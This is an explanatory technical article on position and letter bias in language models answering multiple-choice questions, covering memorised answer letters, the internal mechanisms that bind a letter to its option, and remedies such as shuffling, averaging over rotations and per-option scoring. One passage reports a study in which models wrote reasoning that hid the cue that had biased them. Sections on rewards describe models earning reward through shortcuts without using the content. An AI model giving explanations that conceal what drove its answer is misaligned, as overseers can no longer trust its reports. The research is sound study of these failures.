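Current models show little sign of this kind of memory where researchers have looked for it. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested six decision models and two ordinary language models on classifying photos and satellite images, with the 100 or 62 possible categories listed in their published order and in three random orders. The open models' accuracy in the published order ranged from 0.9 points below to 1.3 points above their average across the random orders, which is within ordinary variation. Jev showed no consistent gain from the published order.

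GPT-6 Luna was the exception, with accuracy 1.1 to 1.5 points higher in the published order in all four comparisons. By the formula above, memorising the correct positions for little more than 1% of the images would be enough to produce this gain, but a preference for certain positions could also explain it. When Wongso and colleagues asked Luna to pick a published text from four almost identical ones, it chose the first in 97% of requests. If the published order happens to put more of the correct categories in positions Luna prefers, its accuracy would rise without any memorisation. Wongso and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

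Models also memorise the text of answer options. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested whether models trained on medical exam questions could reproduce answer options removed from the prompt. Meditron-70B, an open medical model, did so for over 18% of the questions from one exam dataset. A model that has memorised a whole question, including its options, may also do worse when their order changes, so a drop after shuffling shows that the order mattered but not whether the model stored two bits or the full text. The two-bit argument shows how little a model needs to store, but it is still an inference that models store letters in this minimal form.

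### The right text and the wrong letter

Weak symbol binding can also push a model towards a position shortcut. If the model can't connect "carbon dioxide" with "C", its knowledge of photosynthesis doesn't lower the loss on the letter. Much like the model that reads nothing, it then does best by learning how often each letter is correct in the answer key.

In an early demonstration, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) scored three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model on MMLU, once by the letter of the answer and once by its text. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% right by letter, about what guessing would give, but 32% by text. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% by letter and 65% by text. The researchers also asked the models to find the option that contained a given token, which required no knowledge, and only the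 largest model beat chance.

Much smaller models have since learned the skill, so size is not the only factor. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* tested saved copies of Olmo 7B from different points in its pretraining on the colour questions described earlier, in which the prompt gives the answer. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100%, even though the model still did poorly on harder benchmarks. The gap between the score of the chosen letter and the others was small at first and kept widening with further training. While the gap is small, a slight preference for a letter can reverse a correct choice.

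A training experiment supports the idea that answering in the multiple-choice format is a separate skill. In *Fine-Tune on the Format*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) studied partly trained models that often picked the right text but failed to give its letter. Fine-tuning these models on a separate set of multiple-choice questions improved their multiple-choice performance on all but one of the test datasets. But such training doesn't necessarily remove the preference for a position. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the preference persists through fine-tuning and attributed it to weak symbol binding (linking each option's letter to its text).

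### How a model turns its choice into a letter

A language model is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, small units that copy information from one token to another. To find out where in the model binding happens, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts with different correct letters, copy some of the internal numbers from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied numbers play a causal role in the choice.

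Lieberum and colleagues applied this to the largest Chinchilla model, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They calculated how much each component adds directly to the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the positive effect. Copying only those 45 components' outputs from one prompt into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first prompt's answer.

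Lieberum and colleagues call the most informative of the 45 "correct letter" heads. At the last token of the prompt, these heads attend to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's score. They attend to the letter rather than the option text, so the model seems to have largely selected an option by this point. They appear to get the information about which letter to attend to from other heads, which attend to the text of the correct option.

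The researchers then studied how a correct letter head identifies its target. Part of the signal appeared to encode "the Nth item in a list", which would work with any labels. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the same signal recovered only a third to a half of the loss, and with the numbers 1 to 4 Chinchilla could barely do the task. The mechanism therefore depends partly on list order and partly on the familiar letters.

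Among the 45 components, a few attention heads attended mostly to one fixed letter whichever option was correct, and many of the non-attention components strongly raised the scores of just one or two letters. These components could bias the model toward particular letters, although the experiment did not test for this.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* found a similar division of labour in newer, smaller models. The researchers moved the correct answer between positions and patched one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was decisive, and a single attention head there was responsible for the effect. When they kept the answer in place and changed the labels from letters to numbers, layer 29 was decisive. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

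When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo and of a small Qwen model first gave some probability to the default letters A, B, C and D, even though these were not in the prompt. The models switched to the right letters only in later layers.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, traced where a model's choice appears as it processes the prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal numbers, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answering school science questions. In the middle layers, one probe could identify the chosen option from the numbers at the end of the list of options, before the model had processed the word "Answer".

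To separate position from letter, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random and left the option texts where they were. At the end of the list, the probe could still identify the chosen option's position, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, it could identify the letter but not the position. This suggests that the models choose an option first, keep track of it by its place in the list, and find its letter later. If so, models normally use position as an intermediate step, even when they answer correctly, and a preference for one position could act at that step without involving the letters. The point about preference is an inference, since Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias.

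### Whether each option carries a mark of correctness

In one simple account, the model marks each option as right or wrong while reading it, then looks up the letter of the option with the strongest mark. Wong and colleagues found evidence for such a mark. A probe applied at the line break after each option could predict whether the model would choose it. A probe trained on the science questions also worked almost perfectly on colour questions.

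The mark also affected the answer. Wong and colleagues ran each model on a question and on a version with two letters swapped, then copied only the strength of the mark from the first run to the second. Copying it moved the original answer's score 87% of the way back in Llama and 45% in Qwen when they matched the options by letter, but had almost no effect when they matched them by text. The mark therefore seems to be tied to the label as much as to the content.

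It cannot be the whole mechanism, because a model that reads from left to right computes its representation of an option only from the text up to that point. If the question is "Which of these numbers is the largest?" and the first option is 7, the model can't yet mark 7 as right or wrong, because it has not reached the other numbers. The same problem arises with any question printed after its options, because the model processes the options before it reaches the question.

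Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answers 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly when the options come first, compared with 98.6% when the question comes first. The attention heads that contribute most to the correct letter are nearly the same in both orders. This suggests that the model has another way to compare options, probably after it has read the whole prompt, and uses it even when the question comes first and marks would be possible. The overlap is not conclusive, because the same final heads could receive information from different earlier parts of the model.

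### Preferences from pretraining and from solved examples

A model may prefer a letter before any multiple-choice training. Lelièvre and colleagues describe one possible source, the letter's frequency in ordinary text. "A" is also an English word, so it may appear more often than "D". *Answer, Assemble, Ace* gives a possible example from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layer 20 favours A fairly strongly, perhaps because the token is common, but this preference largely disappears two layers later.

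Both accounts are inferences. To test them, researchers would have to pretrain models on texts with different letter frequencies and compare their preferences.

Later training can make a model less sensitive to order. Wongso and colleagues compared four open decision models with the language models they were fine-tuned from. The original models, which answered by letter, chose the same category under all three random orders for 55% to 57% of the images. The decision models did so for 66% to 80%. Some of the improvement may come from how the models run rather than from their training, because one of the four combines two orders of the options for every answer. But another, GLiDE-27B, also reached 80% without that step.

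A prompt can also introduce a position preference without changing the model's parameters. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with solved examples, and reordered the options in those examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose A more often on new questions. When A was wrong, they often wrote reasoning that supported it, and their explanations systematically left out the pattern that had influenced them. Because only the arrangement of the examples changed, the experiment is good evidence that the pattern caused the preference, but this applies to learning within a prompt rather than to training.

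Those models are several generations old. The more recent tests by Li and colleagues used ordinary solved examples, so they don't show how newer models would respond to examples that all had the answer A.

### Rewarding only the final letter

Reinforcement learning can push a model further towards a favoured letter than cross-entropy training does. Take the uneven key again, with B correct 40% of the time, and a model that learns nothing from the content. If it answers B with probability $q_B$ and earns 1 for a right letter and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

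$$0.4\,q_B + 0.2\,(1-q_B) = 0.2 + 0.2\,q_B$$

If B is the correct answer to 40% of the training questions, more than any other letter, a model can earn reward without reading the options. When the reward depends only on choosing the correct letter, such a model's average reward is highest if it always answers B. Its cross-entropy loss is lowest when it gives B a probability of 0.4, because cross-entropy, unlike the reward, penalizes too much confidence in B whenever B is wrong.

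Even with a balanced key, a lucky or biased answer gets the same reward as an informed one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model answer the same prompt several times and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the model answers the gas question eight times and chooses C, the correct option, in six of them. Those six answers get a reward of 1 each, the average is 0.75, and training strengthens all six, even if the model chose C only because it was the third option.

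*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) calls this failure "permutation-blindness". Its modified training method compares a model's answers to the same question with the options in several orders, and rewards consistency. Under four rotations of the gas question, a model that always chose C would be right only once, while one that chose carbon dioxide would be right every time. The method reduced selection bias in tests with three base models and seven benchmarks. Rewards that take order into account can therefore reduce the bias, but this doesn't establish that ordinary letter rewards created it, since the models could have had it before reinforcement learning began.

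*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models learn other features of the format this way. It studies reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer against the key, and reports that models learn patterns tied to how many options the training questions have. When the wrong options were plausible enough, training worked even on two-option questions, where a guess is right half the time. The paper also notes that the developers of two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, had avoided the format by dropping multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as open ones.

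A reward model, which is trained to score other models' answers, can have a position preference of its own. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found such preferences in strong reward models, both on multiple-choice questions and when the choices appeared in ordinary text. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning could pass these preferences on to the model being trained. A balanced answer key would not prevent that, because the reward would come from the reward model's score rather than the key.

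## Remedies that keep all options in one list

Most remedies for a position shortcut still show the model all the options in one lettered list, and either change the training or correct the answers afterwards. They are usually easier to adopt than a system redesigned to score each option separately, so per-option scoring has to outperform them to justify the redesign. The easiest remedy, an instruction in the prompt, did not work for Zheng and colleagues. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, and its recall spread on MMLU rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

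### Shuffling the options during training

A training program can shuffle a question's options each time the question comes up, label them A to D in the new order, and update the target letter to match the correct option's new label. Without the last step, the program would often train the model on wrong answers.

A rule that uses only the question and the position then does no better than chance. Let $r_j(q)$ be the probability that such a rule gives to position $j$ on question $q$. Because the program draws the order at random, the correct option is equally likely to be at each of the $K$ positions, and the rule's expected accuracy is

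$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\, r_j(q) = \frac{1}{K}$$

This holds for "always pick C" and for a rule that stores a separate letter for each question. Any such rule has an expected cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln K$, the loss from giving every option equal probability.

The argument holds only if the options appear in a new order in each epoch, or pass through the training data. A single shuffle before training balances the answer key, but each question keeps the same correct letter throughout training, so the model can still memorise it.

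Shuffling does not prevent a model from memorising the answer text. A model that has memorised "carbon dioxide" as the answer to the gas question can choose it wherever it appears in the list. The model can reach full accuracy on the training questions, and never change its answers when the options are reordered, even if it has learned nothing that helps with a new question.

Shuffling also corrects an existing position preference more strongly under some training methods than under others. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and gives A a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three letters 0.2. On shuffled options, its average cross-entropy loss is higher than that of a model that gives all four letters equal probability, so training reduces the preference. If reinforcement learning instead gives a reward of 1 for the correct letter and 0 otherwise, both models average 0.25.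 With this reward, shuffling removes the incentive to learn a position preference on questions where the model is guessing, but it doesn't correct a preference the model already has.

In *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules*, Liu, Sun and Wang (2026) shuffled the options while fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, to make decisions such as whether to approve a refund. They then made 365 variants of 120 test cases by changing the option order, the option names or the spacing, while keeping the correct answer the same. The model's choice changed in only one variant. That is a very low rate for letter prediction, but they did not train a version without shuffling, so the result doesn't show how much shuffling contributed. The model also answered 113 of the 120 original cases correctly, which left few uncertain answers to flip. The section on isolating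 the options within a single pass describes a matched comparison of training with and without shuffling.

### Training the link between letter and text

If weak symbol binding causes the shortcut, a developer could train the binding directly. Xue and colleagues tried this in 2024 on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 MMLU training questions to produce only the correct letter. They then moved every correct answer in the test set to the same position, and repeated this for each position in turn. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of these models with that of versions trained by the researchers' new method.

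| Model | Training | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | letter only | 54.6 | 65.7 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| 7B | new method | 55.0 | 49.5 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.4 |
| 13B | letter only | 59.2 | 54.8 | 64.6 | 56.3 | 61.5 |
| 13B | new method | 60.0 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 56.8 |

The paper's bias score is the average absolute difference between the original accuracy and the four accuracies measured after moving the answers. For the 7B model trained on letters, the differences are 11.1, 9.0, 3.8 and 6.8 points, which average 7.7. The 13B model's bias score is 3.8.

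On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, the scores were lower (1.3 and 2.8). Xue and colleagues suspect that the training data shape the bias, because the answer key of CommonsenseQA's training set is almost perfectly balanced and MMLU's is not. But MMLU's imbalance is small. Its training key has 22.2% A, 25.8% B, 26.9% C and 25.1% D, so a model that learned these shares would lower its loss by only about 0.0025 nats per question. The 7B model also did best when the correct answers were at A, the rarest letter in the key. CommonsenseQA was much easier for both models, with accuracies around 80%, and accurate models tend to flip less, so its lower scores may have little to do with the key.

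The new method adds three things to letter-only training. The model has to produce the option text as well as the letter, as in "C. carbon dioxide". The loss gives extra weight to the letter when the model is unsure of it. Finally, the model sees wrong pairs of a letter and a text, such as "B. oxygen", with a loss that makes them less likely. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of a wrong pair, the added loss is

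$$\max(0,\ \ell - \ln\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small threshold between 0.0001 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a wrong pair with an average token probability of 0.05 adds $\ln 5$, or 1.61, to the loss. Once that probability falls below 0.01, the pair adds nothing.

Adding the option text alone lowered the 7B model's bias score on MMLU from 7.7 to 4.7 but raised the 13B model's from 3.8 to 5.6. Putting extra weight on the letter reduced the scores to 3.0 and 3.1, and adding the wrong pairs reduced them further to 2.7 and 3.0. Accuracy in the original order rose by less than a point. The 7B model still had a gap of 8.9 points between its best and worst positions, down from 20.1, and its best position had moved from A to D.

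These results are weak evidence that better binding was the cause. All the wrong pairs use the text of a wrong option, so the model never learns to reject the correct text with the wrong letter, such as "B. carbon dioxide", which is the error that a failure of binding would produce. About a quarter of the wrong pairs match a line of the printed list, and those teach the model only that the option is wrong. Xue and colleagues measured binding by how often a model chose its most common answer across all possible orders of the options. This also measures sensitivity to order, so it should improve when the bias score falls.

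Simple shuffling did about as well. When Xue and colleagues instead gave the 7B model one extra shuffled copy of each training question, its bias score was also 2.7, and its accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 55.0% for the new method. They also trained on every possible order of the options for a small part of the questions. This reduced the bias substantially, and they concluded that most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data.

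### Rewarding the same answer under every order

Later training methods reward a model for choosing the same option text when the order changes. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* shows the model each question with its options in five orders (the four rotations and the reversed list) and samples several answers for each order. An answer gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It gets another +1 if its text is the single most common choice across all five orders, and −1 otherwise. The reward also includes small terms for length and format. Training then makes answers more likely if their reward is above the average across all five orders, whereas ordinary GRPO treats each order as a separate prompt.

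Suppose a model always answers C to the gas question. Over the five orders, C stands for carbon dioxide, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and nitrogen. Ignoring the small terms, the correct answer gets +1 for correctness and −1 for disagreeing with the most common choice, nitrogen, for a total of 0. The two nitrogen answers each get −1 for being wrong and +1 for agreeing, also a total of 0. Hydrogen and oxygen get −2 each. The average is −0.8, and carbon dioxide and nitrogen are equally far above it, so the first step of training strengthens "nitrogen" as much as "carbon dioxide". A model that always chose carbon dioxide would get +2 on each answer, so the reward favours the right behaviour overall, but it can stabilise a wrong answer during training.

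The researchers fine-tuned three models with this method and compared it with ordinary GRPO and Xue and colleagues' method. They tested the models on all 24 orders. The table gives results for two of the models on a 100-question sample of MMLU and on GPQA. Consistency is the average share of the orders under which a model gives its most common answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Fine-tuning | MMLU sample: accuracy | MMLU sample: consistency | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: consistency |
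|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 54.2 | 68.9 | 27.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Xue and colleagues' method | 56.9 | 69.1 | 29.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary GRPO | 67.3 | 77.9 | 29.5 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO with consistency | 67.9 | 81.9 | 32.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 76.5 | 86.0 | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Xue and colleagues' method | 84.3 | 92.0 | 52.1 | 72.8 |
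| Qwen3-32B | ordinary GRPO | 85.2 | 91.4 | 53.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | GRPO with consistency | 86.8 | 91.8 | 54.1 | 75.1 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement in consistency. On GPQA, it produced 15.6 points of the full method's 17.2-point gain for Llama, and 14.4 of 15.2 points for Qwen3-32B. The consistency reward mattered more for the third model, Qwen3-8B, whose consistency on GPQA was 63.2% with ordinary GRPO and 72.4% with the full method. Xue and colleagues' method worked well on Qwen3-32B but barely changed Llama's consistency on the MMLU sample.

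Consistency can improve much more than accuracy. On GPQA, Llama's consistency rose by 17.2 points, but its accuracy rose by only 4.8 points to 32.1%, which is still not far above guessing.

The trained models also remained sensitive to order. On JudgeBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two responses, Llama gave consistent answers 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed, but 45.5% when only the order changed. Changing the letters would therefore not have removed most of the remaining inconsistency.

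Training that reduces selection bias on one dataset may not reduce it on another. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with LoRA to reduce its selection bias. On ARC, a set of school science questions, reordering the options changed 51.7% of the original model's answers. Training on ARC lowered this to 13.7%, but training on medical exam questions lowered it only to 41.3%. On QASC, another science dataset, the medical training raised the share of changed answers from 65.4% to 90.4% and lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 24.4%. Training on ARC also raised the recall spread on ARC from 10.8 to 17.8 points, even though far fewer answers changed, so a method can improve one measure while worsening the other.

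### Averaging over rotations

A correction at answer time needs no training. The evaluator asks the question under every rotation of the options, matches each letter's probability to the text it stood for, and averages:

$$\bar{p}(o) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} p_s\big(\text{letter of } o \text{ in rotation } s\big)$$

Suppose a model's knowledge alone would give carbon dioxide a probability of 0.45, oxygen 0.30, nitrogen 0.15 and hydrogen 0.10. Suppose it also prefers A, with a prior of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter. If these probabilities and priors combine by multiplication, the model's final probabilities are as follows.

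| Order from A to D | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, hydrogen | **0.46** | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide | 0.27 | 0.14 | **0.41** | 0.18 |
| carbon dioxide, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen | 0.21 | 0.10 | **0.62** | 0.07 |
| nitrogen, carbon dioxide, hydrogen, oxygen | 0.26 | 0.26 | **0.39** | 0.09 |
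| Average | 0.30 | 0.15 | **0.44** | 0.10 |

The model gets the question wrong in the original order because oxygen is at A. Each option appears at A once across the four rotations, so the preference for A largely cancels out, and the average favours carbon dioxide. A majority vote gives the same answer by three to one.

*Bits or permutations?* measured the benefit on two small Qwen3 models, using 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. Averaging over four rotations of the options raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Adding the second order produced more than half of the gain. Averaging probabilities and taking a vote gave similar accuracy. Averaging also made the models less overconfident. The smaller model's average confidence fell from 68% to 58%, close to its new accuracy of 55%.

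Voting can also help a current closed model. *PageRecall* asked Claude Sonnet 5 each question with the options in their original order, in reverse order and in one rotation. Voting changed four of the 50 test answers, all from wrong to right, and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. The gain may not come from reordering, because voting over three answers can correct random mistakes even if order has no effect, and *PageRecall* did not test three repeats of the original order. After voting, the answer was still D 20 times, compared with 22 before.

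The main drawback of rotation averaging is that every added option requires another run of the model, and a reasoning model has to write out a full answer in each run. Rotation averaging takes no less computation than per-option scoring, which also needs one run per option but includes only one option in each run instead of the whole list. An evaluator can save time by processing the four orders together, since the computer then has to read the model's parameters only once.

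Averaging over rotations also does not make the answer fully independent of order. In *Bits or permutations?*, the smaller model's answers differed between two single orders on 41.6% of questions. Its answers averaged over the four rotations of the original list still differed from those averaged over the four rotations of the reversed list on 19.3%. For the larger model the figures were 27.7% and 15.3%. *Set-LLM* (2025) notes that a majority vote over all possible orders can make any model independent of order. This works because reordering the list does not change the full set of orders, provided that ties are not broken by position. But it takes 24 runs for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten.

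### Dividing out the letter prior

Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, needs much less computation because it estimates the model's letter preference once and then removes it from every answer. In the example above, the original order gave oxygen 0.46 and carbon dioxide 0.35. Dividing by the priors of their letters gives 0.46/0.4 = 1.15 for oxygen and 0.35/0.2 = 1.75 for carbon dioxide. Doing the same for the other two options and rescaling gives probabilities of about 0.30, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.10, the values the model's knowledge alone would give. Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting log-probabilities, hence the name "prior subtraction".

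To estimate the prior, PriDe runs all the rotations on a small sample of questions, averages each letter's log-probability over them so that the content cancels out, and applies a softmax. The evaluator needs no answer key. With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question on average.

On MMLU, PriDe cut the recall spread of LLaMA-30B from 8.5 to 3.6 points, almost as much as averaging over rotations, which cut it to 3.2. But PriDe raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 54.0%, while averaging raised it to 57.2%. PriDe changed 11.8% of the answers outside the sample. Of these, 31% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another. The method also needs the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers.

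The calculation assumes a model has the same letter preference on every question. Ok and colleagues found that removing an average preference makes accuracy more even across positions but does not make individual answers more stable. Across their open models, on benchmarks with at least three options, PriDe reduced the average accuracy gap from 16.7 to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because some questions stopped flipping while others started. The share of model pairs whose ranking depended on the order of the options also stayed the same, at 15.4%.

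They compared this with asking each question twice, in its original and reversed order, and multiplying each option's two probabilities. This reduced the accuracy gap to 8.2 points, removed about a third of the flips, and lowered the share of unstable rankings to 10.6%. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the two outer positions over the two inner ones. In the gas example, oxygen and hydrogen are each at A once, while carbon dioxide never is. Carbon dioxide still beats oxygen, but only by 1.125 to 1, whereas a model with no letter preference would give 2.25 to 1. Dividing out the prior before multiplying reduced the average accuracy gap further, to 5.3 points.

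### Errors that voting cannot repair

Averaging over orders removes the influence of position, but the model may still be wrong about the content of the options. If the two leading probabilities in the example were swapped, the model's knowledge would favour oxygen with 0.45 and give carbon dioxide 0.30. The model would then answer correctly only when carbon dioxide is at A. Averaging would make it choose oxygen every time, which would reduce its flip rate to zero and its accuracy on this question from 25% to zero.

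In practice, the correction often makes a model's existing mistakes more stable. In Ok and colleagues' tests, multiplying the original and reversed probabilities raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer under every rotation by 6.2 points. For about nine in ten of the questions that became consistently wrong, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other.

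Averaging also cannot help when the model has lost the ability to tell the options apart. *Bits or permutations?* compressed the smaller Qwen3 model to three bits per parameter, after which it chose A 87% of the time and got 25.4% of the questions right. Averaging over four rotations of the options cancelled the preference for A, but accuracy rose only to 26.0%.

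## Scoring each option on its own

Per-option scoring removes the list of options from the prompt. All the remedies so far keep the list, so each option's position is still available to the model.

### From four inputs to four probabilities

In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) describe a current version for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A program first writes one input for each option, putting the option after an exam question or in the gap of an incomplete sentence. The gas question again becomes four inputs.

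The same model processes each input separately, from left to right, so only the last token's representation can draw on the whole input. For option $k$, this representation is a vector $h_k$. A small head takes the dot product of $h_k$ with a learned vector $w$, which gives the score $s_k = w \cdot h_k$. For the smallest model, $w$ has 1,024 entries, and these are the only parameters the head adds.

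A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$, and the cross-entropy loss for the correct option $c$ is

$$L = -\ln p_c = -s_c + \ln\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The slope of the last term with respect to $s_k$ is $p_k$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{for the correct option} \\ p_k & \text{for every other option} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model gives carbon dioxide a score of 2, oxygen 1, nitrogen 0.5 and hydrogen 0.

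| Option | Score | $e^{s}$ | Probability | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| oxygen | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| nitrogen | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| hydrogen | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The loss is 0.55. Training moves each score against its slope, so the score for carbon dioxide rises and the other three fall. It lowers the score for oxygen, the highest-scoring wrong option, by almost three times as much as the score for hydrogen. If a step changed each score by exactly the size of its slope, the probability of carbon dioxide would rise to 0.71. A real step changes the model's parameters, which all four inputs share, so the scores move only roughly in these proportions.

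### Why the model cannot learn a position

Each option's score is a function of the question and that option alone, $s_k = g(q, o_k)$. If we reorder the list so that place $k$ holds the option that used to be at place $\pi(k)$, the score at place $k$ becomes $g(q, o_{\pi(k)})$, which is the old $s_{\pi(k)}$. The softmax denominator doesn't change, because it adds up the same numbers in a different order. The probability at place $k$ is therefore the old $p_{\pi(k)}$, so each option keeps its probability when it moves.

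Reversing the order of the options in the gas question gives hydrogen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and oxygen. Their probabilities are 0.08, 0.58, 0.13 and 0.21, and the answer is still carbon dioxide.

If two options have the same text, $g$ receives the same input twice and returns the same score, so the two get equal probability. Four copies of "carbon dioxide" get 0.25 each, whatever the model's parameters. The model therefore cannot learn a rule such as "pick the third option", which would require giving the third copy a higher probability than the others.

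Scoring each option separately gives a stronger guarantee than shuffling, which removes the reward for a position shortcut but doesn't make the shortcut impossible to represent. Even if the third option were correct in every training question, a model trained with per-option scoring could not learn that rule. It also could not memorise the correct letter for each question, though it could memorise the text of the answer. Except for ties, its flip rate and its recall spread under rotation are both zero.

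A flip rate of zero does not mean the model is accurate, because a model that always gives the longest option the highest score also has a flip rate of zero.

A zero flip rate doesn't prove that a system ignores position. A program could sort the options alphabetically before printing them as a lettered list. Every original order would then produce the same prompt, but the model could still favour whichever option is listed third. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted options this way for two fine-tuned models. Sorting from Z to A instead changed 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of the other's.

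### What a new option can change

The ratio between two options' probabilities is $e^{s_a - s_b}$, whatever else is on the list, so a new option can win but can't change the order of the existing ones. Carbon dioxide scores 2 and oxygen scores 1, which gives a ratio of $e^{2-1}$, or 2.72 to 1. If helium is added with a score of 1.5, it takes 0.26 of the probability. Carbon dioxide falls from 0.58 to 0.43 and oxygen from 0.21 to 0.16, but the ratio between them is still 2.72 to 1.

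R. Duncan Luce made this property an axiom in his 1959 theory of choice. Teng and colleagues use Luce's theorem to prove a converse. Any system that gives every option a nonzero probability, ignores the order of the list and obeys Luce's axiom must be a softmax over scores that each depend on one option alone.

The proof starts with a reference option $r$. Let $v(a)$ be the ratio of $a$'s probability to $r$'s when those are the only two options. By the axiom, this ratio stays the same when $b$ is added to the list, so the odds of $a$ against $b$ in the list of all three are $v(a)/v(b)$. Also by the axiom, these odds are the same in every other list containing both $a$ and $b$. Setting $s_a = \ln v(a)$ gives the softmax.

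A system that lets options affect one another's scores can pass a test for both properties, but only if each score happens not to depend on the other options.

Under the axiom, adding a near-copy of one option also takes probability from unrelated options. If "CO2" is added to the gas question and also scores 2, each of the two names gets 0.37, and oxygen falls from 0.21 to 0.13. Most people would want the two names to share the original 0.58 and oxygen to stay at 0.21. The ranking doesn't change, but a program that acts only when the top probability exceeds 0.5 would no longer give an answer. Merging duplicates before scoring avoids this.

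### Three parts of a score

A score can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the right answer. To see which reasons matter, split it into three parts:

$$s_k = a(q) + b(o_k) + m(q, o_k)$$

Here $a(q)$ is the average score that the question gives to a large pool of options. The option part, $b(o_k)$, is how far that option's average over many questions lies above or below the overall average. The rest, $m(q, o_k)$, is the match between this question and this option. The scores in the gas example might break down like this:

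| Option | Question part | Option part | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| oxygen | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| nitrogen | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hydrogen | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The question part $a(q)$ cancels in the softmax because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same $e^{a(q)}$. Changing it from −1 to 10 would not change any of the four probabilities.

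The option part does not cancel. By itself it would give oxygen a probability of 0.39, carbon dioxide and nitrogen 0.24 each, and hydrogen 0.14. A model that ignored the question would therefore answer "oxygen". On a question where nitrogen is correct, the match score must be more than 0.5 higher for nitrogen than for oxygen to outweigh the option part.

Training can create such a head start in the same way that an uneven answer key creates a preference for a letter. Suppose the model can adjust each text's option part freely. Every question that lists "oxygen" then pushes on the same number, and the pushes balance when

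$$\sum (p_{\text{oxygen}} - y_{\text{oxygen}}) = 0$$

where $y$ is 1 if oxygen is correct and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the questions that list it. At that point, the average probability of "oxygen" equals the share of those questions on which it is correct. If that share is a half for oxygen and a tenth for hydrogen, the model learns to prefer oxygen. Shuffling has no effect on this, because the preference attaches to the text.

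A real model would learn features of the texts, such as their length or style, and could use them to score options it was not trained on. *SWAG* (2018), which introduced the sentence-continuation dataset, reports that a model given only the four endings chose the right one 43.6% of the time. Scoring each option separately can thus remove the position shortcut but still let a model rely on features of the option texts.

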